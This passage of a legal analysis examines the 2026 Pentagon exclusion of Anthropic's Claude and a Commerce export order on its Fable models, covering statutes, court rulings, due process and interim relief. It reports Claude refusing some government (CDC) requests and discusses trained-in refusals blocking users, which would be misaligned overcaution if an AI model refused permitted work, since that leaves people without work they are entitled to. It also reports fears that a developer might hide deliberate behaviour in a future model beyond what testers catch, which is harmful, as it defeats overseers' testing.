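The claim about exports shows how much § 4821 changes. Legal writers in 2026 mostly doubted that Commerce's powers reached hosted models. The Harvard Law Review essay called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Reddie described a grey zone in which neither companies nor governments know where responsibility lies. Rozenshtein thought it far from clear that remote use was an export, but he called the legal framework "at least … facially plausible". On an ultra vires claim, Commerce may need only a plausible reading.

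Anthropic's best reply would have been that Congress gave Commerce power over exports, and that a service is not an export, however much a court defers to the agency. The catch-all clause that defeated Changji does not clearly defeat this argument, because it covers only actions that carry out the same subchapter. But Anthropic would also have had to identify a specific prohibition that Commerce violated, and Congress never expressly forbade controls on remote access. The bureau's opinions that cloud use is not an export would not supply that prohibition, because a court that doubts whether it can enforce a regulation this way is unlikely to enforce an advisory opinion.

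The § 4817 claim is somewhat stronger because it rests on a step that Congress required. If Commerce never identified models like Fable through the interagency process, a judge could find that it plainly violated the statute. However, the phrase "interim controls" gives the government an argument about timing. Anthropic would also have had to defeat the other legal basis, the regulation on military-intelligence users, and there a court would probably refuse to consider whether the evidence justified a worldwide requirement.

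The Harvard essay raises another argument, that the regulations exempt software its owner has already distributed widely. Fable had been on general sale for three days, but the exemption is an awkward fit because customers had received a service, not a copy. Legion made a similar argument under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for many American sanctions. It claimed that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the Act does not let the President restrict. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so in one respect the Act may suit hosted models better than the regulations do. But Lutnick had not relied on the Act, and Commerce could have answered Legion by saying so. Legion did not make a First Amendment claim, according to SAN.

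Retaliation might have been Anthropic's most promising constitutional claim, because the company would not have had to prove that a model is speech. It had criticised the government in its own words, and Judge Rita Lin had already found that it would probably succeed on such a claim against the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had celebrated the June order. But within two weeks officials had also held back GPT-5.6, which makes it harder to argue that they singled out Anthropic.

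A plaintiff with a sound claim would still face limits on the remedy. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the order vacated, but courts usually trace the power to vacate to the APA, and the D.C. Circuit describes ultra vires review as a way to obtain an injunction. Since Trump v. CASA (2025), a federal court can generally grant an injunction only as broad as the plaintiff needs for complete relief. Legion might therefore have won access only for its own Canadian staff. An injunction for Anthropic could have reopened the models to all of its customers, because Anthropic needed to serve everyone.

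Urgency would not have made up for a weak claim. Legion said it could never recover the ground it lost because AI develops so fast, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Changji also argued that the harm and the public interest favoured it strongly enough to justify an injunction. The D.C. Circuit replied that a plaintiff must at least raise a serious legal question, and that Changji had not. By then, Changji had been on the Entity List for two years.

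## Statutory appeal to a named court: the exclusion of Claude from Pentagon supply

Congress gave suppliers excluded under FASCSA a right to challenge the exclusion in court, so they do not have to rely on an ultra vires claim. A supplier can get a full review of the exclusion's legality, but only from the D.C. Circuit and only if it files within 60 days.

Lawyers call this a statutory petition for review. In an ordinary APA suit, the plaintiff normally has six years to sue, can often choose between several district courts, and can appeal if it loses. For a statutory petition, Congress names the court in the statute, usually a court of appeals, and sets a short deadline. The statute also specifies the record and the grounds for overturning the decision, and bars other ways to challenge it. The government gets one ruling for the whole country, and the challenger skips the district court stage,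 which can take a year or more. But a challenger that misses the deadline generally loses its case, and one that draws an unsympathetic panel of three judges cannot try another court.

### The two supply-chain statutes

Under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, an agency normally takes four steps to exclude a supplier:

1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend the exclusion after reviewing any risk assessment.
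2. The agency tells the supplier about the recommendation and, as far as security allows, the reasons for it. The supplier has 30 days to respond.
3. The head of the agency finds in writing that the supply-chain risk makes the exclusion necessary for national security, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The finding must also specify which purchases it covers.
4. The agency notifies the relevant committees of Congress.

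If the agency head finds that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, he can exclude the supplier first and hear its response later. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth did this with Anthropic.

41 U.S.C. § 1327 provides for the court challenge. The 60 days run from the date the supplier receives notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The D.C. Circuit reviews the information that the agency head relied on, with special rules for classified material. It must overturn the exclusion if the agency acted arbitrarily, violated the Constitution, exceeded its statutory power or skipped a required procedure, or if the exclusion lacks substantial support in the record as a whole. By contrast, Changji, the spinning mill on the Entity List, could not get the same court to examine the facts.

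Anthropic received its notice on 4 March 2026 and petitioned on 9 March, although it had until early May. On 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed the exclusion. Anthropic then filed a second, "protective" petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Without it, the government might have argued that the June decision had replaced the one under review and that Anthropic had missed the deadline to challenge the new decision. The court combined the two petitions on 24 June.

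The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, also requires written findings that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The main differences are these:

| | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can exclude a supplier | The head of any executive agency | The Pentagon |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "Any person" | "An adversary" |
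| What that person might do | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it |
| What the exclusion protects | Information technology generally | National security systems |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Required unless the matter is urgent | Not required by the statute |
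| Court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | None named, so a federal district court under the APA |

### The dispute over two contractual limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, these barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

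Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. He said the company was not questioning the military's operational expertise, and he offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected to giving a vendor a say in lawful military operations. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests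 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These concerns are serious because a commander needs to know in advance whether the software will do what he asks. Anthropic answered that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model and that the company had worked to fix the problem. Amodei told the department that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company.

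The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael finished his risk memorandum on 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March. Anthropic received a separate notice under each of the two statutes on 4 March. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Under both designations, anyone could still use Claude outside Pentagon work. According to notes published by Lawfare, a government lawyer said at a hearing in California that Hegseth had no legal authority beyond the purchases covered by the statute. The government later conceded that no statute supported his broader order to contractors. In April, MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could use Claude except in their Pentagon work.

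In practice that boundary is hard to draw. For example, it is unclear whether a contractor that runs its personnel software on Claude is using Claude in a Pentagon contract. The National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including Hegseth's broader order, would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

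### What counts as a supply-chain risk

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims about § 3252 and the February announcements. She rejected its separate claim that the President had exceeded his legal authority, and its claims against some of the agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under § 4713 in a 2–1 decision written by Judge Gregory Katsas.

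Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic had become a supply-chain risk by insisting on contract terms that gave it an "operational veto". Lin disagreed because § 3252 concerns an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system. She took those words to cover hacking and other covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Congress had passed the law out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. She reasoned that the statute would hardly limit the Secretary if a supplier became an adversary by asking awkward questions or negotiating stubbornly.

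Katsas interpreted "manipulate" in § 4713 to mean that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the nearby references to sabotage and malice meant the supplier had to have a bad motive. The majority replied that people can manipulate things without bad intentions, and that the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive. According to the National Law Review, the majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but § 4713 did not require one.

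The courts therefore did not contradict each other on this point. But the majority's interpretation fits Claude's training better than it fits the two limits that started the dispute. Those limits were contract terms, which do not change how software works, and Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. The majority could connect the limits to the definition because Anthropic also trains some of its values into Claude, which gave the Pentagon a reason to wonder whether the model would refuse an order that the company disliked.

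### The evidence

Lin examined each claim in Michael's memorandum. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has installed, and the government did not dispute this. An installed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

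The government then changed its argument. Michael warned in a court statement on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but his next statement, a week later, mentioned only the risk from updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. That argument has some force, because testers cannot try every request and might miss a behaviour that the developer had deliberately hidden. But the government offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its only remaining basis was distrust of Anthropic, and Lin held that this was not evidence of likely sabotage, even with the greatest deference to the government.

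The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the exclusion. It cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, times when those restrictions had blocked government users' requests, and the disagreement about the overseas operation. The majority thought these incidents had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

Much of this difference follows from the statutes, because a company's honest refusal is good evidence that its product may not do a task, but not that the company will commit sabotage. Deference also mattered, because the judges drew different conclusions from the same operation. Lin emphasised that Amodei had confirmed he had no objection and that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use of Claude. The majority emphasised that the question had come up at all. The D.C. Circuit required only a reasonable determination, so it could accept the Pentagon's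 interpretation of the incident without deciding whether that interpretation was the best one.

### Less intrusive measures

Both statutes require the Secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, so their definitions of risk cannot explain why the courts disagreed on this point. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit in May that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

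Lin found that Hegseth had repeated the statutory phrase without any sign that officials had considered alternatives. The department could have used its ordinary procurement powers to remove Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help. The government argued that those powers would not adequately address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. But Michael had not given that reason in his memorandum, and the ordinary rules also seemed to cover subcontractors.

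The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing its uses of Claude system by system, a process that would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. It also doubted that the designation had done Anthropic special harm. The majority noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. It reasoned that an ordinary contract termination would have been just as stigmatising if officials had given the same security reasons.

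The majority had a sensible practical reason, since auditing every use of Claude could take months. But Lin's ruling follows the statute more closely. The statute requires officials to find that milder measures are unavailable, and this requirement means little if they do not have to show that they considered any. If an agency may always exclude a product entirely because doing so is simpler, it can almost always make the finding.

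### Retaliation for speech

The government may refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms, but it may not punish a company for criticising it. In the California case, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same actions without the speech.

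Lin found strong evidence of motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the company's risk had grown partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The announcements came the day after Amodei's public refusal. She also pointed to Michael's "very close" email and the government's later work with Anthropic on Mythos as signs that officials did not really fear sabotage.

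The government argued that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin answered that the government had elsewhere said it feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. If the danger existed whatever the contract said, Anthropic could not have avoided it by signing. The government might have replied that the refusal made a remote danger more believable by showing officials how far the company would go to impose its views.

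The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety and the exclusion. The department had never retaliated during years of that advocacy, and it kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. In the majority's view, the department excluded Claude because Anthropic rejected a term that the department considered essential.

The First Amendment applies equally in both courts, but they were reviewing different actions. Lin also had to consider the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A ban at agencies with no role in national security is harder to explain as a response to a military contract dispute than an exclusion limited to the Pentagon is.

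The majority also considered Anthropic's general support for AI regulation, which the department had tolerated for years, while Lin focused on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon in this dispute. Officials may tolerate a company's support for regulation and still punish it for embarrassing them during a negotiation. The majority's evidence is therefore less convincing as an answer to the claim that Lin accepted. It helps the government more on the narrower question of whether the department would have excluded a company that refused the same terms in private.

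### If the courts had swapped cases

The opinion suggests that the majority might have ruled for Anthropic under § 3252. The majority thought "adversary" and "subvert" more clearly imply hostile intent, and it accepted Lin's finding that Anthropic had none. If so, the different definitions explain that part of the result.

Under § 4713, Lin might have had to accept that Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk even if it meant no harm. But she would probably still have overturned the exclusion because officials had not considered milder measures, and perhaps also because they had retaliated. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, whereas the D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing afterwards. The broader statute made the government's case easier, but the government still needed judges willing to trust its brief findings and its account of its motives.

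### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She applied the common interpretive rule that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to those before it. In § 4713, "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she would have limited the phrase to manipulation that is deliberately subversive or deceptive. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked, even if the restrictions were lawful and the contractor acted in good faith.

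The National Law Review gives examples of how broadly the majority's interpretation could apply. A company that sells software subscriptions could "deny" the government access, because it can cut off customers who do not pay. A developer that sends out updates can "manipulate" its application. An agency would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary and that milder measures were unavailable, but the majority was lenient about those findings.

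The best argument for the majority is that Congress wrote a broader definition into the 2018 statute than into the earlier one, replacing "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". A product can also fail a soldier regardless of why its maker restricted it. Thayer argued this in the only outside brief filed in support of the government before the panel ruled, writing that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without intent to sabotage.

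Henderson can answer that "any person" describes who might cause the harm, not what they must do, since an American employee can commit sabotage too. That seems right, but it doesn't explain the change from "subvert" to "manipulate", and the majority's interpretation is at least natural. Her warning about the consequences is harder to answer, because almost every software supplier controls how its product works, and Congress probably did not intend to let agencies treat ordinary commercial features as security threats.

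### The Chinese military company cases

Courts have also examined the Pentagon's evidence in challenges to its list of Chinese military companies, which bars them from certain contracts. Companies challenge their listing under the APA in a district court, because the statute behind the list does not send challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. The district court asks whether substantial evidence supports the listing, meaning enough relevant evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion.

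Xiaomi, a phone maker, won an injunction in March 2021 against its inclusion on an earlier version of the list. The Pentagon had relied mainly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI. The judge found this evidence inadequate because hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award and 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi two months later.

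The drone maker DJI lost in a district court in September 2025. The judge rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons but found the others sufficient, including the military uses of DJI's technology. DJI had a policy against using its drones in combat, but the judge considered it irrelevant because the drones were useful to armies anyway.

In July 2025 the same judge had upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles. On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had denied Hesai a proper chance to respond. It sent the case back but left Hesai on the list because it had found only procedural errors, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in the Anthropic ruling.

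Lin examined the evidence much as the court did in the Xiaomi ruling. The D.C. Circuit's decision on Anthropic is closer to the DJI case, because the majority upheld the exclusion for reasons that did not depend on Michael's fear of a shutdown during an operation. A developer may therefore disprove the most alarming claim in the government's file and still lose if a less alarming one satisfies the statute. How much the court defers to the government also matters. Judges in the list cases asked whether evidence supported each of the Pentagon's main reasons, and Chinese companies sometimes received closer factual review than Anthropic did in the D.C. Circuit.

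### The rehearing petition and the Ninth Circuit

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before the full court (en banc). The full court normally rehears a case only if the panel has departed from precedent or the case raises a question of exceptional importance.

In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objected that Hegseth had skipped the statute's notice procedure, that the majority's due-process ruling conflicted with the court's precedents, and that the judges had ignored direct evidence of retaliation. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic complained that a law aimed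 at hostile foreign actors now "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

On 10 November a think tank aligned with President Trump urged the court to refuse a rehearing, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government also opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). But the legal question looks broad, because the majority's definition of "manipulate" applies to every agency that buys software. The government does have a point that the facts are unusual, since few suppliers train their products to refuse orders.

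Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, when he published that prediction. If it refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. If the full court rehears the case, the exclusion will probably remain in force in the meantime, because the court refused in April to suspend it.

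The government had also appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. When she issued her final ruling in August, that appeal was on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit decided its case. A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction, so the government would need a new appeal to overturn the August ruling. It had 60 days from the entry of judgment to file one.

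Even if Anthropic defeats both designations, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude. Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

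## Hearings before or after the restriction, and interim relief

The exclusion had already taken effect when the Pentagon's notice reached Anthropic on 4 March, and it stayed in effect throughout the D.C. case. A developer can avoid being restricted while it contests the restriction if the government hears its objections first, or if a court grants interim relief, meaning a stay or injunction that suspends the restriction during the challenge.

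### Mathews v. Eldridge

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Due process normally means notice and a chance to answer, often only in writing. This hearing may take place before the government acts or afterward, when the developer is trying to get the decision reversed.

Courts choose between the two with a test from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976). Officials had told George Eldridge that they thought he was no longer disabled, let him reply in writing and then stopped his disability benefits. He argued that they owed him an oral hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

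1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, and how much more procedure would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the burden of the extra procedure

Eldridge lost, even though he might have had to wait more than a year for his hearing. If he won at that hearing, he would receive every payment he had missed. A developer that wins late isn't compensated for what it lost while waiting, so in that respect it has a stronger interest in an early hearing. But the government in *Eldridge* was mostly trying to save money and staff time, and preventing harm from a dangerous model is a much better reason to act before a hearing.

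The order on Fable shows how the test might apply to a model that officials consider dangerous now. Anthropic would first have had to show that it had lost some liberty or property. That can be difficult in export law, because courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Anthropic could have pointed to its existing contracts and the American customers it had to cut off. If a court accepted that argument, the private interest would have been large, since the company lost all the users of two models overnight.

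The risk of error is high when a restriction rests on one technical report that the developer has not seen. The developer's engineers might spot a mistake within hours, for example that the testers had used an old version of the safeguards. But they also have a motive to understate the problem, and officials can't quickly check everything they say.

The government's interest in acting before a hearing depends on how soon someone could do harm. If anyone could use the bypass that night, a month of written submissions would be far too slow. It also depends on whether warning the developer would add to the danger. When the Treasury freezes a suspected terrorist group's bank account, it gives no warning because the group would move the money. A developer that hosts its own model can do little with a warning except repair the model or switch it off. But a developer that expected a ban on open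 weights could publish them first, and no later order would bring them back.

For a hosted model, urgency is usually a reason to shorten the hearing rather than drop it. Officials could call the developer's technical staff, give them a few hours to answer, and send written reasons within days. If David Sacks's account of June is right, Anthropic got something like that call. It may have been enough for the first night, but a call is a poor substitute for a hearing once a restriction has lasted two weeks.

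### How the two courts ruled on prior notice

In the California case, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government should have heard Anthropic before designating it. The court found a protected liberty interest because the designation both damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for government work. Officials could have avoided a serious mistake by asking Anthropic, which could have explained that it has no access to installed models. That would have answered the main fear in the Pentagon's memorandum. Instead, Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation during the lawsuit.

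The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards or sue. Lin accepted that later process can be enough in an emergency, and that the Pentagon can often lawfully use § 3252 without prior notice, for instance against a foreign company that has no due process rights. But she found no emergency here, because the remaining worry was about future versions of Claude, and the Pentagon decides when to install those. Secrecy did not explain the lack of notice either, since the government had filed its whole record on the public docket.

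The D.C. Circuit rejected the same kind of claim. According to the opinion, listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, the Pentagon had "promptly notified" Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons, then given it a fair chance to contest them. The court also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the statute's notice procedure as harmless, whereas Lin had held that the procedural errors the Pentagon conceded under § 3252 were not harmless.

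Five weeks before that ruling, the D.C. Circuit had ruled for Hesai, the sensor maker on the list of Chinese military companies. The court noted that the statute behind that list doesn't expressly require notice, but held that the Constitution does and that failing to give notice was not harmless (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Anthropic's case may differ because Congress wrote an exception for urgent cases into FASCSA and Hegseth invoked it. But a statute can't by itself settle what the Constitution requires, and the conflict with Hesai looks like one of Anthropic's better arguments for a rehearing.

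The harmless error rule also complicates a challenge over a missing hearing, because a court asks whether the hearing would have changed the result. If an agency excludes a company, hears it later and reaffirms its decision, that is evidence that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing. But officials who have publicly called a company a security risk are less free to change their minds than officials who are still deciding. The government can fairly reply that sending the case back for another hearing would waste time if the company has already made all its points.

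### The urgency exception and the request of 17 April

The urgency exception that Hegseth used, § 4713(c), only lets an agency head "temporarily delay" notice. The agency head must still give the supplier notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent matter.

It is doubtful that the Pentagon's case was urgent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic pointed out that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use Claude. The government could answer that an army cannot remove software in a day, and that a slow removal is a reason to start early. That explains why the department kept Claude for a while, but not why it couldn't spend the first 30 of those days hearing Anthropic's response, as the ordinary procedure requires. Those 30 days would have ended on 3 April.

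On 17 April Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rescind the exclusion. The request put its court challenge at risk, because a company that asks an agency to reconsider a decision usually can't challenge it in court until the agency answers. Two days after the oral argument in May, the D.C. Circuit ordered further briefs. Anthropic replied that it had only told the government about evidence already before the court and had not started a formal reconsideration, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026). The Pentagon refused the request on 3 June but urged the court to decide the merits, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026).

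The second petition also brought the June refusal before the court. Anthropic called the refusal cursory and contradictory. It objected to the Pentagon's new claim that the exclusion had never depended on a particular view of the company's access to installed models, according to MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026). The petition led to another round of briefs, which ended on 3 August.

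Anthropic may have weakened its due process claim by asking for rescission, since the Pentagon could then show that it had considered the company's objections. But if the company had not asked, the government could have told the court that Anthropic had ignored the hearing it was offered.

### The tests for interim relief

A stay suspends the decision under review, while a preliminary injunction orders the defendant to do or not do something until the case ends. The tests are nearly the same. Under Nken v. Holder (2009), a court deciding whether to grant a stay considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will probably win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm the other side, and where the public interest lies. Under Winter v. NRDC (2008), an applicant for a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win, that it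 is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour granting it. When the government is the opposing party, courts merge the last two considerations.

Harm is irreparable if a final judgment cannot make up for it. Lost money usually doesn't count, because the losing party can repay it, but it does count if the law gives the winner no way to recover it.

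Winter shows how much weight courts give to military interests at this stage. Environmental groups had won limits to protect whales from the Navy's use of sonar in training. The Supreme Court lifted the limits it was asked to review. It held that even if the groups had shown irreparable harm, the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the possible injury to the animals.

### The injunction of 26 March and the refusal of 8 April

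Lin granted a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. She found that the government had probably violated due process and that the Pentagon had no legitimate basis for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the President's announcement. Like her final ruling, it allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by lawful means.

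On 8 April a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the other statute. In a statement attached to the order, listed on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket page, the judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and declined to say who would probably win. They accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, since it had no way to recover its losses, but thought the harm mainly financial. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and he had told employees that Claude was the second most popular app in the App Store. The panel weighed the harm to Anthropic against the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

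That conflict was with Iran. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the ruling a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The two courts considered different measures, because only the case before Lin covered the bans that went beyond Pentagon work. More than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

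The courts also classified the harm differently. In her final ruling in August, Lin treated the violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights as irreparable in itself. The D.C. panel saw no proof that the company had been speaking less freely during the case, so it counted the alleged retaliation as another financial loss. Lin also found no specific security risk that the government's measures would prevent. She refused to delay her permanent injunction even for a week, because the preliminary one had been in effect for five months and the government had not identified any damage from it.

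The panel's fear that a stay would force an unwanted supplier on the military is harder to assess. A stay would have suspended the exclusion, but the Pentagon could presumably still have cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic under ordinary procurement law, as it could under Lin's injunction. The fear is more convincing when applied to contractors, who could have kept using Claude in Pentagon work unless the department rewrote their contracts one by one.

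The government also suggested that FASCSA gives the D.C. Circuit no power to grant a stay, but the panel left that question open. If the government is right, a supplier excluded under the statute cannot get interim relief from the only court that can hear its case.

### How long the cases took

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found in 2026 that the leading model keeps its lead for a median of about 49 days. The table compares that period with how long each step took.

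| Step | Dates in 2026 | Days | Share of a 49-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction in California | 9 to 26 March | 17 | 0.3 |
| Export order on Fable and Mythos | 12 to 30 June | 18 | 0.4 |
| D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay, from the motion | 11 March to 8 April | 28 | 0.6 |
| Pentagon's refusal to rescind | 17 April to 3 June | 47 | 1.0 |
| Final ruling in California | 9 March to 27 August | 171 | 3.5 |
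| D.C. Circuit's judgment | 9 March to 25 September | 200 | 4.1 |

If its case took as long as either final ruling did, a developer whose model ranked first on the day of the restriction would probably get a decision after several others had taken the lead. Interim relief can come in time. If Anthropic had sued over the export order on 12 June and a judge had moved as fast as Lin did, an injunction would have come on 29 June, one day before Lutnick lifted the order. But Congress has so severely limited the claims available in export cases that Anthropic would have struggled to show it was likely to win.

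The comparison is limited because models go on earning money after they lose first place, and half of all leads last longer than the median. It also applies better to the export order than to the Pentagon's exclusion. The June letter named two models, which lose commercial value as better ones appear, while the exclusion applies to Anthropic as a supplier and so affects its next model as much as its current one.

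### What a late victory is worth

For the same reason, a late victory helps a developer more against an exclusion than against a restriction on one model. Overturning an exclusion lets the developer compete for future contracts, clears its name and gives other companies a ruling to cite. A developer that wins a case about an outdated model sets a precedent but recovers little of the lost business.

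The counterargument is that wrongly suspending a restriction can do more harm than wrongly keeping it. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's network during the suspension, the government can restore the restriction but can't undo the attack. In the Pentagon case, Judge Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

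Judge Richard Posner put this trade-off into a formula in American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products (1986). A court should grant a preliminary injunction if

*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d

where *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win, *H*ₚ is the harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses the injunction, and *H*_d is the harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. Suppose a developer has a 70% chance of winning and would lose $300 million while it waits. The left side is $210 million. The right side is 30% of the expected harm from leaving the model available, so the court should refuse only if that harm exceeds $700 million. A 1% chance of an attack costing $20 billion comes to $200 million, and the developer gets its injunction. If the chance is 5%, the expected harm is $1 billion and it doesn't.

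The formula was designed for disputes between two companies and is poorly suited to disputes over dangerous models. It discounts the harm from an attack by the chance that the government will lose the case, even though an attack harms its victims just as much if the restriction turns out to have been unlawful. If the court counts the harm in full, it should refuse the injunction once the expected harm passes $210 million instead of $700 million. Taken too far, though, that reasoning would let an agency enforce any unlawful order by alleging a large enough catastrophe. The judge therefore has to examine whether the 1% or 5% estimate is sound, which is a technical question.

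The harm from a mistaken restriction is not always "contained" to one company. The June order also cut off Legion's developers and, for two weeks, the partners who were using Mythos to defend computer systems. If a court considers the attacks a model might enable, it should also consider those the model might prevent.

### Expiry dates, faster hearings, partial access and compensation

Legislators could reduce the harm to developers from waiting for a hearing, without stopping officials from acting quickly, by giving restrictions an expiry date. The government, rather than the developer, would then bear the consequences of delay. Under a similar rule in American mining law, federal inspectors must immediately stop a mine that creates an imminent danger to the public, but their order lapses after 30 days unless the agency holds a public hearing at or near the site. The Supreme Court upheld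 the power to issue such orders without a prior hearing in Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981).

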